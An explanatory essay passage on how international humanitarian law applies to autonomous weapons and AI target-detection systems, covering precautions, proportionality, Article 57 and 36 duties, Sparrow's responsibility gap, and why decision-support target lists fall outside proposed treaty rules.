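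An attacker must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, but the law sets no percentage above which an attack is allowed. Lawyers take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The ICRC adds that the information must be up to date and that the attacker must keep collecting it until launch, and during the attack where possible. If a drone could look at the farm within the hour, a commander who strikes on yesterday's image has broken this duty, even if a tank turns out to be there. If no drone is free until next week, the duty does not require a drone check, but the commander still needs enough reason to believe that the object is a military objective, and a 24% chance is hard to describe as enough.

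The second look should establish that the object is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, and that it still works. Someone then has to find out who is in the farmhouse. In the proportionality judgement, uncertainty about the target reduces the expected military advantage but not the danger to civilians. If there is a 24% chance that the object is a tank, the attacker can expect about a quarter of the advantage of destroying one, but the family in the farmhouse is in the same danger whether or not the detector was right. Lawyers have not agreed on a formula like this, though it is hard to see how a commander could honestly count the full value of a tank at those odds.

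Even if the tank is there and the attack would be proportionate, the attacker must, as far as feasible, choose a weapon and a time that limit harm to the family. Waiting for the tank to drive off might be enough. Warning the family would also alert the tank's crew, and the law does not require a warning when circumstances do not permit one.

### Can a commander approve all tanks in advance?

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This standard is demanding, but the user makes the judgement when activating the weapon, not before each strike.

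The ICRC's reasoning depends on counting each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Ten strikes on ten tanks are therefore ten attacks, and the commander must assess all of them before the first begins. Several states, including Germany, Britain and the United States, want to judge military advantage over an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve one finite aim, such as disabling an air-defence system by destroying its radars. It rejects this approach for ten unrelated tanks in one valley, so in its view the value of destroying the first nine cannot justify killing a family to destroy the tenth.

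Tanks are military objectives by nature, so advance approval can satisfy much of the duty of distinction for them. A group of international lawyers quoted by the ICRC thought that blanket classification of most other objects would "negate the obligation to continually validate" a target.

However, objects with a particular green paint are not a class of military objectives, as tanks are, because a civilian vehicle can have the same spectrum. A farmer might own an old army lorry, for example. In a similar case, the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By that reasoning, a spectral match could be part of a target profile in an evacuated valley, together with a sensor that confirms the shape, but a spectral match alone would not be enough on farmland.

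Proportionality is harder to judge for a whole class of targets, because a tank's military value and the number of people near it both vary. The ICRC wants to address this by restricting autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Its proposals would therefore rule out using an autonomous weapon beside the farm.

The rules on precautions come nearest to requiring approval of individual strikes. The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are not enough, because attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If an attacker could feasibly use a different weapon that reduces civilian harm by letting a person intervene, the law may require its use. The law may therefore require something very like approval when there is a working radio link, a free officer and a useful picture, but not when a missile will hit a ship in eight seconds.

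### Two readings of Article 57

Supporters of human judgement cite Article 57, which addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and say that a machine cannot owe a duty. The ICRC argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine, although machines can do technical tasks in the process. This view has considerable support from governments. In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that human judgement is essential to using such weapons lawfully, and in 2022 a joint statement by 70 states stressed the need for appropriate human control, judgement and involvement.

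Some military lawyers reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. On this reading, the test is whether the attacker took reasonable care and stayed within the limits on harm. If software could verify targets more reliably than an officer, using it might be one of the feasible precautions. They can add that mines and homing missiles have struck targets for decades without anyone approving the particular ship or vehicle, and that states regulated or banned some of these weapons by treaty instead of treating them all as already unlawful.

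The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is closer to the first reading than American opposition to a treaty might suggest. It accepts that the rules on attacks bind people and not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal judgements, because the commander makes them when deciding to use it. The ICRC also places these judgements before the weapon is activated. The Pentagon and the ICRC differ mainly on how tightly the commander must limit the weapon for those judgements to be meaningful, and on whether states need new law to require those limits.

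The reading based on results works better for distinction than for proportionality. Engineers can test whether software tells tanks from tractors because each test image has a right answer, but they have no such answer for how many farmers' deaths would be excessive for one tank. Two competent officers might disagree about the number, and software trained on past decisions would learn to imitate one armed force's habits. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for the proportionality judgement, but it does not establish that the person must make it separately for each tank in an empty desert.

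### Reviewing the detector before anyone uses it

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews new weapons under its own rules. To review an autonomous weapon with a spectral detector, lawyers would need to know its false-alarm rate over terrain like that where forces expect to use it. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep a draft requirement for tests in realistic and variable environments, which would help establish that rate.

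The ICRC also wants a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. A detector that retrains itself on each image could hardly meet this requirement.

It is less clear whether a satellite's detector that only makes a list needs a review. The list is not a weapon, but Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare, and a standing procedure for turning spectral alerts into strikes looks like a method. States can choose the narrower interpretation, and because they conduct the reviews themselves and usually keep them secret, outsiders may never learn which interpretation they chose.

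### Sparrow's gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes the farmer's tractor for a tank and kills him. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots*, an article of 2007, that there might be nobody whom others could fairly hold responsible. He considered three candidates:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes err, and a machine that learns from experience can act in ways they neither intended nor could predict.
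- The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not choose the tractor, and the more the machine really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be empty.

Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death. If nobody can be responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, he argued, using it is wrong, however accurate it is. He compared these weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are not fit to bear the blame themselves.

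Sparrow's argument fits some systems much better than others. A matched filter flags whatever scores above a threshold that a person set. If it wrongly flags a tractor, an engineer can trace the error to the haze, the spectral signature or the threshold. Sparrow's description is closer to a language-model agent that chooses its own detection programs, as the Chinese Air Target Agent System does.

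In the hardest cases, the user cannot understand or predict the weapon's effects. The ICRC considers using such a weapon equivalent to firing blind, which the law already forbids. If the ICRC is right, the officer is responsible for launching the weapon at all. This argument does not cover the more ordinary case of a well-tested weapon, used sensibly, that makes a rare mistake.

### Commanders, states and developers

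Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not cover a weapon's error, because a weapon has no intent and so cannot commit a crime. The commander can still be guilty directly, for instance if he sends out a weapon knowing that it will attack farm vehicles. But an honest mistake is not a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness.

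A commander who orders 10,000 attacks with a 1% error rate knows that about 100 will hit the wrong target, but can say of each one that he did not expect it to go wrong. A court that examines one strike at a time may therefore find no fault in any of them.

A state can be held responsible without identifying a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. But victims often have no court in which to claim compensation, and there may have been no violation if the attacker took all feasible care. A state could still choose to pay. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

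Relatives had also sued the companies that built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, holding that ordinary injury law does not extend to combat. A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives American contractors a further defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. Legislators could make developers liable for hidden defects or misleading test results. That would encourage developers to report false-alarm figures honestly, but they would still have a good defence if the armed force used the detector in conditions it had never been tested in.

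The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, states that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this wording. It rules out the machine, one of Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility, which he had also rejected. More usefully, the draft calls for states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command, and to investigate and report incidents internally.

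### Does a signature close the gap?

If an officer approved the strike on the tractor, investigators at least have an identifiable person to question about what they saw, and prosecutors can try to prove what that person knew. An officer who knew that the list was 15% accurate and approved the strike without checking further might well be reckless.

But human approval does not guarantee that anyone answers for an error. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike that involved no autonomous weapon killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The operators had watched a driver for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

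Approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. If a reviewer rejects 90% of the detector's 100 false alarms, ten wrong strikes go ahead, all with the reviewer's signature. Had the commander chosen the stricter threshold that produces ten false alarms, a reviewer with the same rejection rate would have let through one. Nine of the ten wrong strikes therefore result from the commander's choice of threshold, which the order may not record. The commander may have had a reason for that choice, since the stricter threshold would also miss some tanks. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in the reviewer's position, who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

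An officer's signature is good evidence of responsibility only if the officer had enough information to judge the target, time to use it, and real freedom to refuse. Even then, others share the responsibility. Article 57 applies to those who "plan" attacks as well as those who decide on them, which could plausibly include the staff who set the threshold. An armed force that wanted to trace responsibility would record, alongside the approving officer's name, who chose the threshold, what error rate they expected on that terrain, and how old the alert was.

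### Why target lists escape the proposed rules

The December 2025 draft covers a weapon, integrated with other technology, that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. If an officer receives a satellite's alerts and orders the strike, the software has not engaged the target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, uses a similar definition. The ICRC's legal paper expressly excludes decision-support systems.

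Part of the reason is that the talks take place under a convention on particular weapons, and a list of coordinates isn't a weapon. Consensus was hard to reach on autonomous weapons and would be harder to reach on decision support, a broad category that could include a weather forecast or a spreadsheet of fuel stocks. There is also a legal argument that no new rule is needed because a human attacker already owes every duty in Article 57.

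If the satellite sent its alerts straight to a drone that attacked the targets, the detector might become part of an autonomous weapon under the draft, although lawyers could argue about whether a satellite and a drone are "functionally integrated". If an officer approved every alert in a few seconds, the same detector may fall outside the definition. Under the draft, states should prevent automation bias as far as possible, but only in connection with autonomous weapons, so this provision would not protect the farmer from that officer's bias.

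Proposals on decision support have been discussed separately. After a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 asked for views on military AI, the ICRC sent the Secretary-General 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems in April 2025, according to its event notice *AI in Military Decision Making*. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, named systems that support decisions to use force as one of three areas needing urgent attention. The Secretary-General's June 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, summarised states' submissions but did not commit any state to them. The Assembly then approved informal exchanges in Geneva, which are not treaty negotiations.

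Without a new treaty, a state could treat its procedure for striking from a target list as a method of warfare under Article 36. It could then review the detector, the threshold and the time allowed for approval together, before an officer receives the first list.
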